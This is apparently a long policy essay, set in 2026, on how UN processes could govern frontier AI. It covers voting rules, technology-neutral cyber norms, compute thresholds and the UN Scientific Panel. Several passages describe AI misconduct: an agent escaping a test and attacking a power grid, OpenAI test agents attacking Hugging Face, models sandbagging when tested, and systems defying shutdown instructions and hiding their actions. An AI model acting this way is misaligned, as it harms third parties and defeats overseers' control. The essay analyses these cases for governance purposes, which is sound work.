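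The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. Since 2021, the parties have moved from considering possible measures to developing an instrument, but that took five years, and any one of them can still block the result.

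### Did the rule do this, or did the governments?

The consensus rule changed the outcome that night. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). They could have opened treaty negotiations at once if a vote had been possible.

But the United States and Israel, like Russia, opposed binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany, which develop such weapons and preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Løvold, who favours a treaty, is more critical of the United States and believes that it and Russia both got what they wanted. Russia's open resistance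 may also have meant that some of the other governments did not need to object.

A European diplomat quoted by RBC-Ukraine said that political will was missing, or at least fell short of what the urgency required. The American suggestion to take five years to agree on a mandate supports this. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can negotiate whole treaties in 15 months. Brazil, Mexico, Austria and four other countries wanted this treaty finished within a year.

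An earlier agreement under the same convention helps to separate the two causes. At a review conference in October 1995, the parties adopted by consensus a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Experts had begun preparing for the conference less than two years before, though Sweden had raised the subject in 1986, so the whole effort took about nine years. Few armed forces depended on such lasers, and the Pentagon had announced a policy against them only weeks earlier. The parties worked under the same consensus rule in 2026, but the military powers are not willing to give up autonomous weapons, as they were with blinding lasers.

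Antena 3 also reports that the convention has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. This overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but even with that protocol and the stricter landmine rules of 1996, two agreements since 1995 would still be a poor record.

### What the Assembly's votes achieved

The General Assembly deals with autonomous weapons in parallel, and states can vote there. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five opponents: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States had voted for milder resolutions in 2023 and 2024, so repeated majority votes had not persuaded it to support negotiations.

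The October vote came a month before the Geneva conference and did not change Russia's position there. Votes on nuclear weapons have failed to change opponents' positions for much longer. According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), the First Committee voted 150 to 7 for a resolution seeking the abolition of nuclear weapons, the 33rd year in a row that the UN has approved one. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

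The Assembly could open treaty negotiations itself by majority vote, rather than only recommend talks. Russia could not veto the negotiations, but it could still refuse to join.

### A cyber treaty that states could vote on

The UN Convention against Cybercrime offers a closer test of the decision rule, because states negotiated it at about the same time as the 2021–2025 OEWG was discussing cyber security by consensus. The convention covers crimes committed using computers and the sharing of electronic evidence between countries, but it does not regulate what states do to each other.

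In December 2019 the Assembly voted to start the process by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Russia had sponsored the resolution, and the United States and the European Union opposed it. In May 2021 the Assembly set rules that required negotiators to try for consensus first, but allowed two thirds of those present and voting to decide a question of substance if that failed. Negotiators held their first session in February 2022 and approved a text on 8 August 2024. The Assembly adopted it without a vote that December.

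The possibility of a vote mattered most at the end of the negotiations. Iran asked for votes on deleting several provisions, including a paragraph protecting human rights, and lost the vote on that paragraph by 102 to 23, with 26 abstentions. The negotiators then approved the whole treaty by consensus. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have withheld its agreement until the paragraph was deleted, but it had little to gain by holding out when it could be outvoted.

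Even so, the negotiators missed their original deadline in February 2024 and had to meet again that summer. They took 29 months, although they could borrow from a European cybercrime treaty of 2001, and five years passed between the vote to begin and the Assembly's adoption of the text. Allowing votes therefore does not guarantee speed. The eleven cyber norms had taken eleven months under consensus, but that does not show that consensus is faster, because a binding treaty among all states is a much bigger task.

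A vote does not bring a treaty into force either. In October 2025, 72 states signed the convention at a ceremony in Hanoi, but the United States did not, and the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The Assembly adopted the UN Scientific Panel's terms of reference by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026 it had to vote on appointing the 40 members, which it approved by 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and most of America's allies voted in favour. The American delegation argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

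If the Assembly had required consensus, the United States could have kept the Panel without members indefinitely. Instead, the experts soon held their first meeting. According to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres told them they had a few months to set up working groups and produce an assessment in time for the first Global Dialogue.

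Voting worked well here because the Panel could start work without American consent. Two American academics sit on it despite their government's opposition. That opposition could still hinder the Panel later, because most leading AI companies are American and the Panel cannot require them to share their test results.

### Speed compared with the conditions behind it

The table compares the rule-making cases. The times for lasers and the cybercrime treaty run from the first preparatory or negotiating session to the agreed text.

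| Case | Time | Could a majority decide? | Recent shock | Earlier text to build on | Great powers agreed | Narrow subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | 17 days | Yes, subject to five vetoes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear accident notification | 5 months | Yes, but nobody forced a vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | About 20 months | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
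| Cybercrime treaty | 29 months | Yes, by two thirds | No | Yes | Not at first | No |
| Autonomous weapons | 12 years and no rules yet | No | No | Only since September 2026 | No | No |

Five cases picked for being fast or slow can only suggest an answer. In these cases, speed is more closely associated with agreement among the great powers than with the decision rule. Shocks also help, though states banned blinding lasers without one.

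Chesterman gives another example of missing will. When governments discussed new AI institutions at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, he writes, there was no appetite for anything ambitious and even less money. A different voting rule would not have supplied either. (He had worked on the report of the UN's advisory body on AI, so he was no opponent of the idea.)

### Who pays for a faster decision

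Voting is faster because the majority can go ahead without the states that disagree. In AI, those may be the states that matter most. If the Assembly adopted a treaty on training frontier models over American objections, American companies could carry on as before, at least at home. Consensus keeps the United States and China in the talks, but it also lets any state, large or small, block a text.

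Supporters of voting can answer that a treaty sometimes changes behaviour in countries that do not join it. The United States did not join the 2008 ban on cluster bombs, but Textron, the last American company making them, announced in 2016 that it would end production. Outside pressure had affected what the company was willing to sell. It had much less effect on the government, which sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its stockpile in 2023 when it thought they were needed.

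States also judge the consensus rule by what it protects. Weber (2025) recounts in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions* that Germany and its partners kept Russia's proposed cyber treaty out of the final report of the cyber talks, which needed consensus. In the same talks, 41 states proposed a majority vote on whether to admit outside organisations that a single government had vetoed. The chair left out this proposal. A general move to majority voting would have helped with the vetoes, but it might also have given Russia the treaty talks that Western governments had resisted for years. Russia had already won General Assembly votes on cyber matters in 2018 and 2019.

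### How much time a new rule could save

For autonomous weapons, a vote in November 2026 would have saved most of the two years that states will now spend on an instrument of uncertain status. A vote in December 2021 might have saved up to five years if two thirds of the parties had been ready to start treaty negotiations then, which nobody tested. Even in August 2026, only 66 of the 128 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. A two-thirds majority would take 86 if every party voted. Abstentions would lower the number needed, and some silent governments would probably have voted yes.

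So a new rule could plausibly have removed two to five of the twelve and a half years since the talks began. It would not have shortened the time governments took to work out what they wanted, and it would not speed up ratification. Tacit acceptance can shorten ratification, but only for changes to a treaty that states have already joined.

Voting instead of seeking consensus would have saved less time in the cyber talks up to 2015, because those years passed mostly between mandates, which the General Assembly could already renew by vote. After 2015, a vote could have produced more norms, but the states that opposed them would have had little reason to follow them.

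For frontier AI, voting can remove nearly all the delay from decisions that take effect without anyone's cooperation, such as appointing experts, commissioning a report or opening negotiations. It can do little to secure binding limits on developers while the United States or China objects. Voting would help most if those two governments agreed and another state blocked consensus, as three states did over the Arms Trade Treaty.

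## Whether norms that name no technology stay current

Technology-neutral norms describe conduct or effects without naming a particular technology, so in principle states do not have to rewrite them whenever a new kind of model appears. They therefore offer a response to the second premise of the argument that slow diplomacy is fatal, which is that agreements are useful only if they keep up with new capabilities. A vote can produce a rule sooner than consensus can, but speed matters less if the rule still fits the technology ten years later.

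### What lawyers mean by neutral

Lawyers use the term "technology neutrality" in several senses, as Reed pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). A law can be neutral in its wording, which means only that it names no technology. It is neutral in effect if it treats alike all technologies that create the same risk. A law can also be neutral between competing technologies, meaning the government is not trying to pick a winner. European regulators did pick one in the 1990s, when they imposed a single mobile phone standard, GSM, to help create a common market for handsets (Maxwell and Bourreau, *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, 2015).

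UN security norms do not regulate markets, so neutrality in wording and neutrality in effect matter more here. A law can have one without the other. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) imagines a law that requires every car to have anti-lock brakes. A more neutral law would set the distance within which a car must stop on a wet road and leave the choice of brakes to the manufacturer. But a car with weak brakes that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit would fail this test even if it were just as safe. The drafters named no braking technology, but they assumed that cars protect people by stopping.

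Equal treatment can even require a law to name technologies. Bennett Moses gives the example of junk faxes and junk emails, which impose different costs, so a law might reasonably restrict faxes more.

### Neutral wording can still be precise

A norm can be precise or vague whether or not it names a technology. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Precise | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Names no technology** | A state must report any digital break-in at a foreign hospital within 72 hours of learning of it | States should not let anyone harm other countries from their territory |
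| **Names a technology** | Developers must test every language model above a certain size before release | Developers of language models should take reasonable care |

In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a particular driver was careful. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are more likely to comply with a law if they can cheaply work out in advance what it requires.

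Most of the UN's cyber norms are standards in this sense, but no court applies them. Judges make a domestic standard more precise as they decide cases. The meaning of a UN norm depends on governments that accuse one another and are free to disagree, so the norm may stay as vague as it was when states adopted it.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes a trade-off between making wording last and giving people legal certainty. He suggests combining abstract and concrete provisions and reviewing them periodically. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, is more sceptical that abstract wording lasts. American copyright law has relied on technology-neutral rules for four decades, but Congress has had to revise it many times. He would write laws for known technologies within a particular field and let courts and agencies decide how far those laws cover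 new ones.

Bennett Moses also doubts that drafting alone can make a law future-proof, because nobody can foresee which ordinary words will become ambiguous. A lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to question the word "mother", but one woman can now carry another's genetic child. Bennett Moses recommends stating a law in terms of the most general goal that still works in practice. A law requiring everyone to act to preserve human life would never go out of date, but it wouldn't lead any car manufacturer to change a design.

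### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best evidence that neutral wording can last. It has no list of forbidden germs. Article I bans biological agents and toxins whenever their type or quantity cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it. This is known as the general purpose criterion. A small anthrax culture may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. The reference to quantities also gives other states some evidence to argue about, since a government with tonnes of anthrax cannot plausibly claim to be testing vaccines. (The later treaty on chemical weapons combines a similar criterion with lists of chemicals.)

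The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention finished their work a year before American researchers first used recombinant DNA techniques to put foreign genes into bacteria. The University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024) quotes a warning that scientists might construct new weapons agents by combining viruses with other genes. But at their first review conference, in 1980, the parties left the treaty unamended and declared that Article I had "proved sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent developments in science.

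Later conferences did the same. In 2016, according to UNODA's *Science and technology*, the parties declared that the convention covers all natural and artificially created or altered agents, however they are produced. The parties have also used these declarations to close a gap unrelated to new science. Article I does not expressly forbid the use of biological weapons. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the parties reaffirmed in 1996 that using them would still violate the convention.

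The reviews matter as much as the wording. Article XII, reproduced in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires them to take new scientific developments into account. Without regular reviews, each government would decide for itself whether a 1972 text covered a virus designed in a laboratory. The declarations they issue also need consensus, but it is relatively easy to reach because states only confirm what they have already promised. Even so, the parties decided in 2022 to develop a mechanism to assess new science and advise them on it. In October 2025 they were still discussing the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which recalls that decision.

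The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention stayed current, but that did not ensure compliance. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing it. Some of the programme's scientists worked on genetically altered germs, which the treaty plainly covered.

A test based on purpose also fails to cover accidents. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a research laboratory in her building. The research was peaceful, so the escape did not breach the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban on developing AI for hostile purposes would likewise not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a company's own test.

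### A threshold that counts training

A precise rule can stop covering the models it was meant to cover. One example is a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

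Such a number has advantages. A developer plans its computing budget before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Kaplow associates this kind of certainty with rules. When lawmakers chose these figures, a larger training run was also the usual way to produce a more capable model.

Developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing during inference, when someone runs the finished model. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning or try many solutions before it answers. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model did better on mathematics problems the more computing it used before answering.

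Two common approximations show why the threshold does not register this. They use N for the number of parameters, the values that a developer adjusts in training, and D for the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D**

**Inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token**

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. The model then uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If the same model runs as an agent and works through 10 million tokens, it uses 10,000 times as much computing and may complete far harder tasks, but its training total is unchanged.

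The threshold still covers part of this change. The AI Act counts computing that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so it counts the training that teaches models to reason at length. It does not count computing used when customers run the model. A small model can also acquire skills with little computing by learning to imitate a larger model's answers. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold. A threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing some dangerous ones.

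The AI Act addresses some of these problems. Its underlying category is models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, so the definition changes as the technology advances. A model that crosses 10^25 operations is only presumed to belong to this category. Its developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. This is close to the mixture that Koops recommends. It works only because the Commission can decide disputed cases, and the UN has no equivalent body.

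### The eleven norms

The cyber norms show how states word a standard of conduct when no such authority exists. They do name a technology, information and communications technology (ICT), but the term is broad enough to cover AI agents, because these run on computers and act through networks.

The norms appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). The table shortens them and adds whether each depends on a state being behind an attack.

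| Norm | What states should do | Needs a state behind the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make ICT more stable and secure | No |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the source | No |
| (c) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts | Yes, on a strict reading |
| (d) | Exchange information and help prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICT | No, but it assumes terrorists or criminals |
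| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy | No |
| (f) | Not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly support such activity | Yes |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure | No |
| (h) | Answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | No |
| (i) | Protect the supply chain and try to stop the spread of malicious tools | No |
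| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies | No |
| (k) | Not attack other states' cyber emergency teams, or use their own for attacks | Yes |

Eight of the eleven norms can therefore apply when no government ordered an attack. But the three that most directly restrain attacks, (c), (f) and (k), depend on a state's involvement.

### An agent that no state sent

Suppose a company in country A is testing an AI agent. To complete its task, the agent escapes from the test environment and takes over a server in country B. From there it breaks into the control system of a power company in country C and causes a blackout. No government ordered the attack or knew about it.

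Norm (c) concerns the use of a state's territory. The term applies as well to AI agents as to human hackers, because both need computers that are physically located somewhere. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) added guidance on each norm. Under its guidance on norm (c), if a state becomes aware of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory, or another state notifies it of one in good faith, it should take reasonable steps to investigate and deal with the problem. This guidance would call for action by both Country A and Country B.

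The term "internationally wrongful acts" is the weak point. In international law, an act is internationally wrongful only if it is attributable to a state and breaches that state's obligations. The company's agent does not act for country A merely because the company is based there, so strictly speaking, nobody has committed the kind of act that norm (c) describes. But the guidance also mentions non-state actors that commit such acts, so a broad reading could include anything that would be wrongful if a state did it.

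An older wording would have fitted the case better. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) traces norm (c) to the principle of due diligence. The International Court of Justice applied that principle in 1949, after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The court never established who laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

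The word "knowingly" remains a problem in either version. The guidance does not expect states to monitor all digital activity on their territory, so country A would probably learn of the attack from the company or from country C. In July 2026 OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it had ended. A government that learns of an attack that late can still investigate, but the attack may already be over.

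Norm (f) protects critical infrastructure, a category that has stayed current because each state decides what belongs in it. A state can include its power grid and could add data centres that run AI services. The norm does not mention hospitals, but the 2021 guidance, issued after the pandemic began, named health care as an example, and the norm itself did not change. Review conferences have similarly kept the biological weapons ban current without changing its text.

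But norm (f) restrains only states that carry out an attack or knowingly support one, so it does not cover the company's accident. It would apply if country A's army had sent the agent, but the word "intentionally" would then raise a problem. Suppose the army told the agent only to collect information, and the agent cut the power to hide its activity. The army carried out the operation but did not intend the damage. Country C could still argue that the norm also covers activity that "otherwise impairs" infrastructure, and that a state is responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders. The norm does not settle whether a state is also responsible for software that does so.

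If no state is behind the attack, country C would do better to invoke norm (h) and ask countries A and B to help stop the activity coming from their territory. It would not have to prove who was responsible. The United Nations report of July 2025 suggests common templates for such requests, which could save time. It is unclear whether the activity would count as "malicious", because a badly contained test may involve no malice.

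Norm (i), on the supply chain, applies to the company's product whether or not a state is involved. The guidance suggests that states require vendors to build in security throughout a product's life, and that they consider independent certification. In July 2025 states added that vendors should put product security ahead of speed to market. Country A could cite the norm and both recommendations to justify rules on how AI companies test their agents.

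The norm's description of a dangerous product fits AI less well. It mentions malicious tools, but a general-purpose model is not one, since it can use the same skill to find flaws for a defender as for an intruder. A "hidden function", such as a secret way into a program, implies that somebody hid it. The agent in the example may have learned to get around obstacles in training without its developer noticing. A ban on secret entry points would not help with that, but a certification scheme that tested the agent's behaviour might.

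Norm (j), on vulnerabilities, is the easiest of these norms to apply. A software flaw is equally dangerous whether a person or an agent discovers it, and the company should report the flaw to the makers of the software its agent broke through. But the time available to fix a flaw has changed. Researchers often give a software maker weeks or months to prepare a fix before they publish a flaw, and they do not exploit it in the meantime. An agent may find a flaw and use it within minutes. If agents find flaws in large numbers, maintainers may also be unable to fix them as fast as they are reported.

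It is less clear whether an agent's tendency to escape is itself a vulnerability under norm (j), because it can cause harm without anyone exploiting it and the developer may have no simple fix to share. But the guidance also refers to sharing technical information about severe incidents, so states could choose to interpret the norm as covering escapes.

Most of the difficulties with these five norms come from words about who acted and what they knew or intended, while most of the terms for places and things still work. This is partly because of where the norms came from. According to UNIDIR (2026), the expert group of 2013 discussed norms derived from existing international law. That law had long dealt with governments and the people who act for them, so "knowingly" and "intentionally" seemed to need no explanation.

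### Words that last because they settle little

States sometimes choose open wording because they disagree, and that wording can last for years without settling the disagreement. The 2015 report notes the "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law". The UN Charter uses "inherent right" for self-defence, a term the report avoids. The 2021 group repeated the phrase and called for continued study.

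Sovereignty is another example. States agree that it applies to their digital activities, but Dominioni and Persi Paoli list it among the principles whose practical application is still disputed, along with non-intervention, the use of force, due diligence and state responsibility. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he could not derive from sovereignty a specific ban on cyber operations short of unlawful intervention. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may breach French sovereignty. If a foreign government sent an AI agent to copy files, France could call this a breach of sovereignty, while Britain might not.

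States disagree about whether existing law has gaps. They discussed the question in their 2025 report and left it for the Global Mechanism. Frontier AI did not cause the disagreement, and a new norm that mentioned AI would not resolve it.

Supporters of durable wording can reply that norms are only a starting point and that guidance and practice supply the detail. Norm (c) is a single sentence. Under the 2021 guidance on it, an affected state should notify the state from which an attack comes, and that state should acknowledge the notice, which does not mean accepting the accusation. A state that lacks the skill to stop an attack may ask other governments or companies for help. These instructions are useful for an incident with an AI agent, and states agreed on them without a new norm.

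The content of norm (i) has also grown. In 2025 states proposed steps under that norm to ensure that the trade in commercial hacking tools complies with international law. The 2015 text mentions malicious tools but not the companies that sell them to governments.

This reply is persuasive about what guidance can do, but less so about how quickly it arrives. The 2021 guidance came six years after the norms, and the experts had to agree on it by consensus too. The voluntary checklist for applying the norms is still unfinished. Neutral wording spares states from renegotiating a norm, but some of the delay remains because they still have to agree on what the norm means.

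However, states can supply some of the detail without consensus. The 2025 report strongly encourages them to publish their own views on how international law applies. The United States and China could each announce that they will treat an escaped agent as falling under norm (c), even if no state sent it. Other governments could then hold them to those statements without waiting for the Global Mechanism to adopt a text.

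### What norms for AI agents could ask of states

States could fix most of the failing words without naming a model, a test or an amount of computing. The table lists some possible norms and what other governments could check.

| Possible norm | What others could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| A state should treat what its AI agents do as its own conduct, even if they exceed their instructions | Whether it accepts responsibility once others have identified the agent as its own | Whether an unidentified agent belongs to it |
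| A state should act on notice that an AI system on its territory is causing serious harm abroad, whoever runs the system | Whether it answered and how quickly | When it first knew |
| A state should require developers to report agents that escape from tests and reach other people's systems | Whether it has such a law and publishes the reports | How many escapes developers missed or concealed |
| A state should not use AI agents to disrupt services that civilians need to survive | Whether a service failed | Who sent the agent, or whether agents are lying dormant in other systems |

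All four would still make sense if the agents of 2030 worked quite differently from those of 2026. But outsiders would have to take a great deal on trust, because they can observe mostly what is public or what happens after the damage, while companies and security services hold the evidence they would need most. Maxwell and Bourreau observe that rules which specify only a result may be unsuitable where compliance is hard to verify and the risk is high, citing safety standards for nuclear power plants. The most dangerous AI systems fit that description, so a neutral norm could state the goal for them but would need to be paired with technical requirements that somebody can check.

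Escaped agents also give governments a new excuse. The 2021 report says that states must not use proxies for wrongful acts online. It also warns that the origin of an attack may not be enough to attribute it to a state, and that accusations need evidence. A government that sent an agent into a foreign power grid could blame a company's failed test, and the victim might be unable to disprove it. States could make this excuse less useful by agreeing that, whether an agent escaped or was sent, a government must help stop it, preserve its records and share them with the victim. A government that refused to share the records would then be disregarding a norm, even if nobody could show who had sent the agent.

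## Standing scientific panels: whether faster evidence brings faster decisions

States often have to argue about facts, such as whether an AI agent escaped from a test or a government sent it, before they can discuss what to do. A standing scientific panel is meant to shorten that argument. Its experts read the available research, judge how reliable it is, publish one account for all governments, and update it as the evidence changes. Delegates can then start from that text instead of bringing rival studies to every meeting. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN Scientific Panel at its first meeting that its work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts".

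Governments that cannot test AI models themselves should benefit most from a scientific panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and says that even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. Without a panel, these governments would depend on what AI companies, or the American and Chinese governments, chose to tell them. Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* quotes Guterres's hope that the Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing".

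A panel can only help with disagreements about facts. Two governments may agree that a model can find flaws in banking software and still disagree about whether its developer should be free to release it.

### Three ways to run a panel

The best-known scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. In AI, the International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the newer UN Scientific Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

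| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate authors, and a bureau elected by governments selects them | The chair selects the writers; about 30 governments and several international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and the writers; advisers can comment but have no veto | The Panel's members |
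| How often it reports | A full assessment every six to seven years, with special reports in between | Every year since January 2025, with shorter updates since October 2025 | Every year, with thematic briefs in between |
| What it may recommend | No particular policy, though it can compare the effects of several | No particular policy | No particular policy; it must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

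None of the three may tell governments what to do, so they differ mainly in how much control governments have over the text. IPCC scientists write the full assessment, but governments help choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary that most politicians read. Each government then has a reason to stand by the findings, since it had a chance to object.

The IPCC process also takes years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree on when the next main reports should appear. On the IPCC's schedule, an assessment of AI begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would be due between late 2028 and late 2029.

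The International AI Safety Report avoids this delay by giving governments no veto. AI companies, research institutes and civil society groups also comment on drafts. But the report's writers found that even a yearly report was too slow, so they issued two short updates in the autumn of 2025, before the second full report in February 2026.

States disagreed about how much control to keep over the UN Scientific Panel. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, who had represented the developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, those countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. In the end, the Assembly kept the power to appoint the members but no power over what they write. States also left open how the Panel would set its own rules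 of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

### Seventeen months to set up, four to report

In September 2024, experts advising the UN proposed a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, as The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). States agreed to create one that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology. They took another eleven months to settle its terms in Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025. The contested vote on the members followed in February 2026.

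The experts were much quicker, publishing a preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after they first met on 3 March. Their first thematic brief came out on 21 September, 82 days later. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

States took about 17 months to set up a body that wrote its first report in four months. The cyber talks were similar, with quick drafting and long arguments about the forum. A standing panel should spare states most of that delay. But its members serve for three years, so the Assembly will have to make new appointments around early 2029, and governments could contest those too.

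The Panel's speed has drawbacks. It summarises existing research instead of doing its own, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Its members broadly support the July report, but nobody expects each of them to endorse every point.

### What the Panel found

The UN Scientific Panel concluded in July that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Two of its charts suggest that progress has accelerated. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from 6.6 to 4.6 months after October 2024.

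The Panel's explanation of why measurement is failing may be more useful to diplomats than the growth rates. Some tests are saturated. A model may also have memorised published answers during training, or it may detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform worse. Agents are even harder to test, because they work through long tasks and sometimes interact with one another. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models. A government may therefore be unable to tell from a reassuring score whether a model is safe.

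The report's clearest example of rapid change is cyber security. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

The September brief covers only the attack on Hugging Face and its implications. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system under three conditions: the system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that all three were present in this attack.

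The immediate lesson, according to the Panel, is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Its graver concern is that agents trained with today's methods may form their own aims, deliberately disregard safety rules and hide what they did. Better security would fix the first problem but might not fix the second, because safeguards designed today could fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

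The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that agents will remain controllable. It recommended looking at aviation, medicine and cyber security, where incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards are common, but warned that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

### What the Panel may not do

Resolution 79/325 restricts the Panel to non-military uses of AI, so it does not assess autonomous weapons or chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. The restriction is awkward for AI agents, because the same model could break into a power grid by accident or on an army's orders. The Panel may study only the accident, even though much of the technical evidence would be the same in both cases. States that want to compare the two will need another source.

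The requirement that the UN Scientific Panel be non-prescriptive is looser in practice than in principle. In principle, the Panel may report that independent testing is rare but may not tell states to require it. Yet in July it wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN platform was a promising option for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*, an Italian article on the September brief, describes the Panel as urging governments not to wait for a full scientific explanation before introducing new protections, which is close to a recommendation.

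Guterres has no such restriction, and he drew the political conclusion when the July report came out, telling governments, "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

In exchange for these limits, the experts keep control of their text. The UN does not review or approve their findings, and the secretariat does not direct their scientific work. Governments can ignore findings they dislike but cannot have them removed.

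### How long the July report stayed current

In a press release, the United Nations called the Panel a body "designed to move with the technology", but several statements in the Panel's first report went out of date within weeks, and one chart was already out of date when the report appeared.

| In the report of 1 July 2026 | Other evidence | Date of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A chart of METR's time horizons with a scale labelled up to four hours | METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more | May 2026, before publication |
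| AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down "in laboratory settings" | OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company | 11 July, ten days after publication |
| A top score of 88% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath | OpenAI reported about 98% on the fourth and hardest tier | September, about two months after publication |

The chart was out of date because the Panel had adapted it from an Epoch AI page with data up to December 2025. Its general message was still right, as the Panel expected agents to take on tasks lasting days or weeks. But a delegate who relied on the chart alone would have underestimated the longest measured time horizon by a factor of about four.

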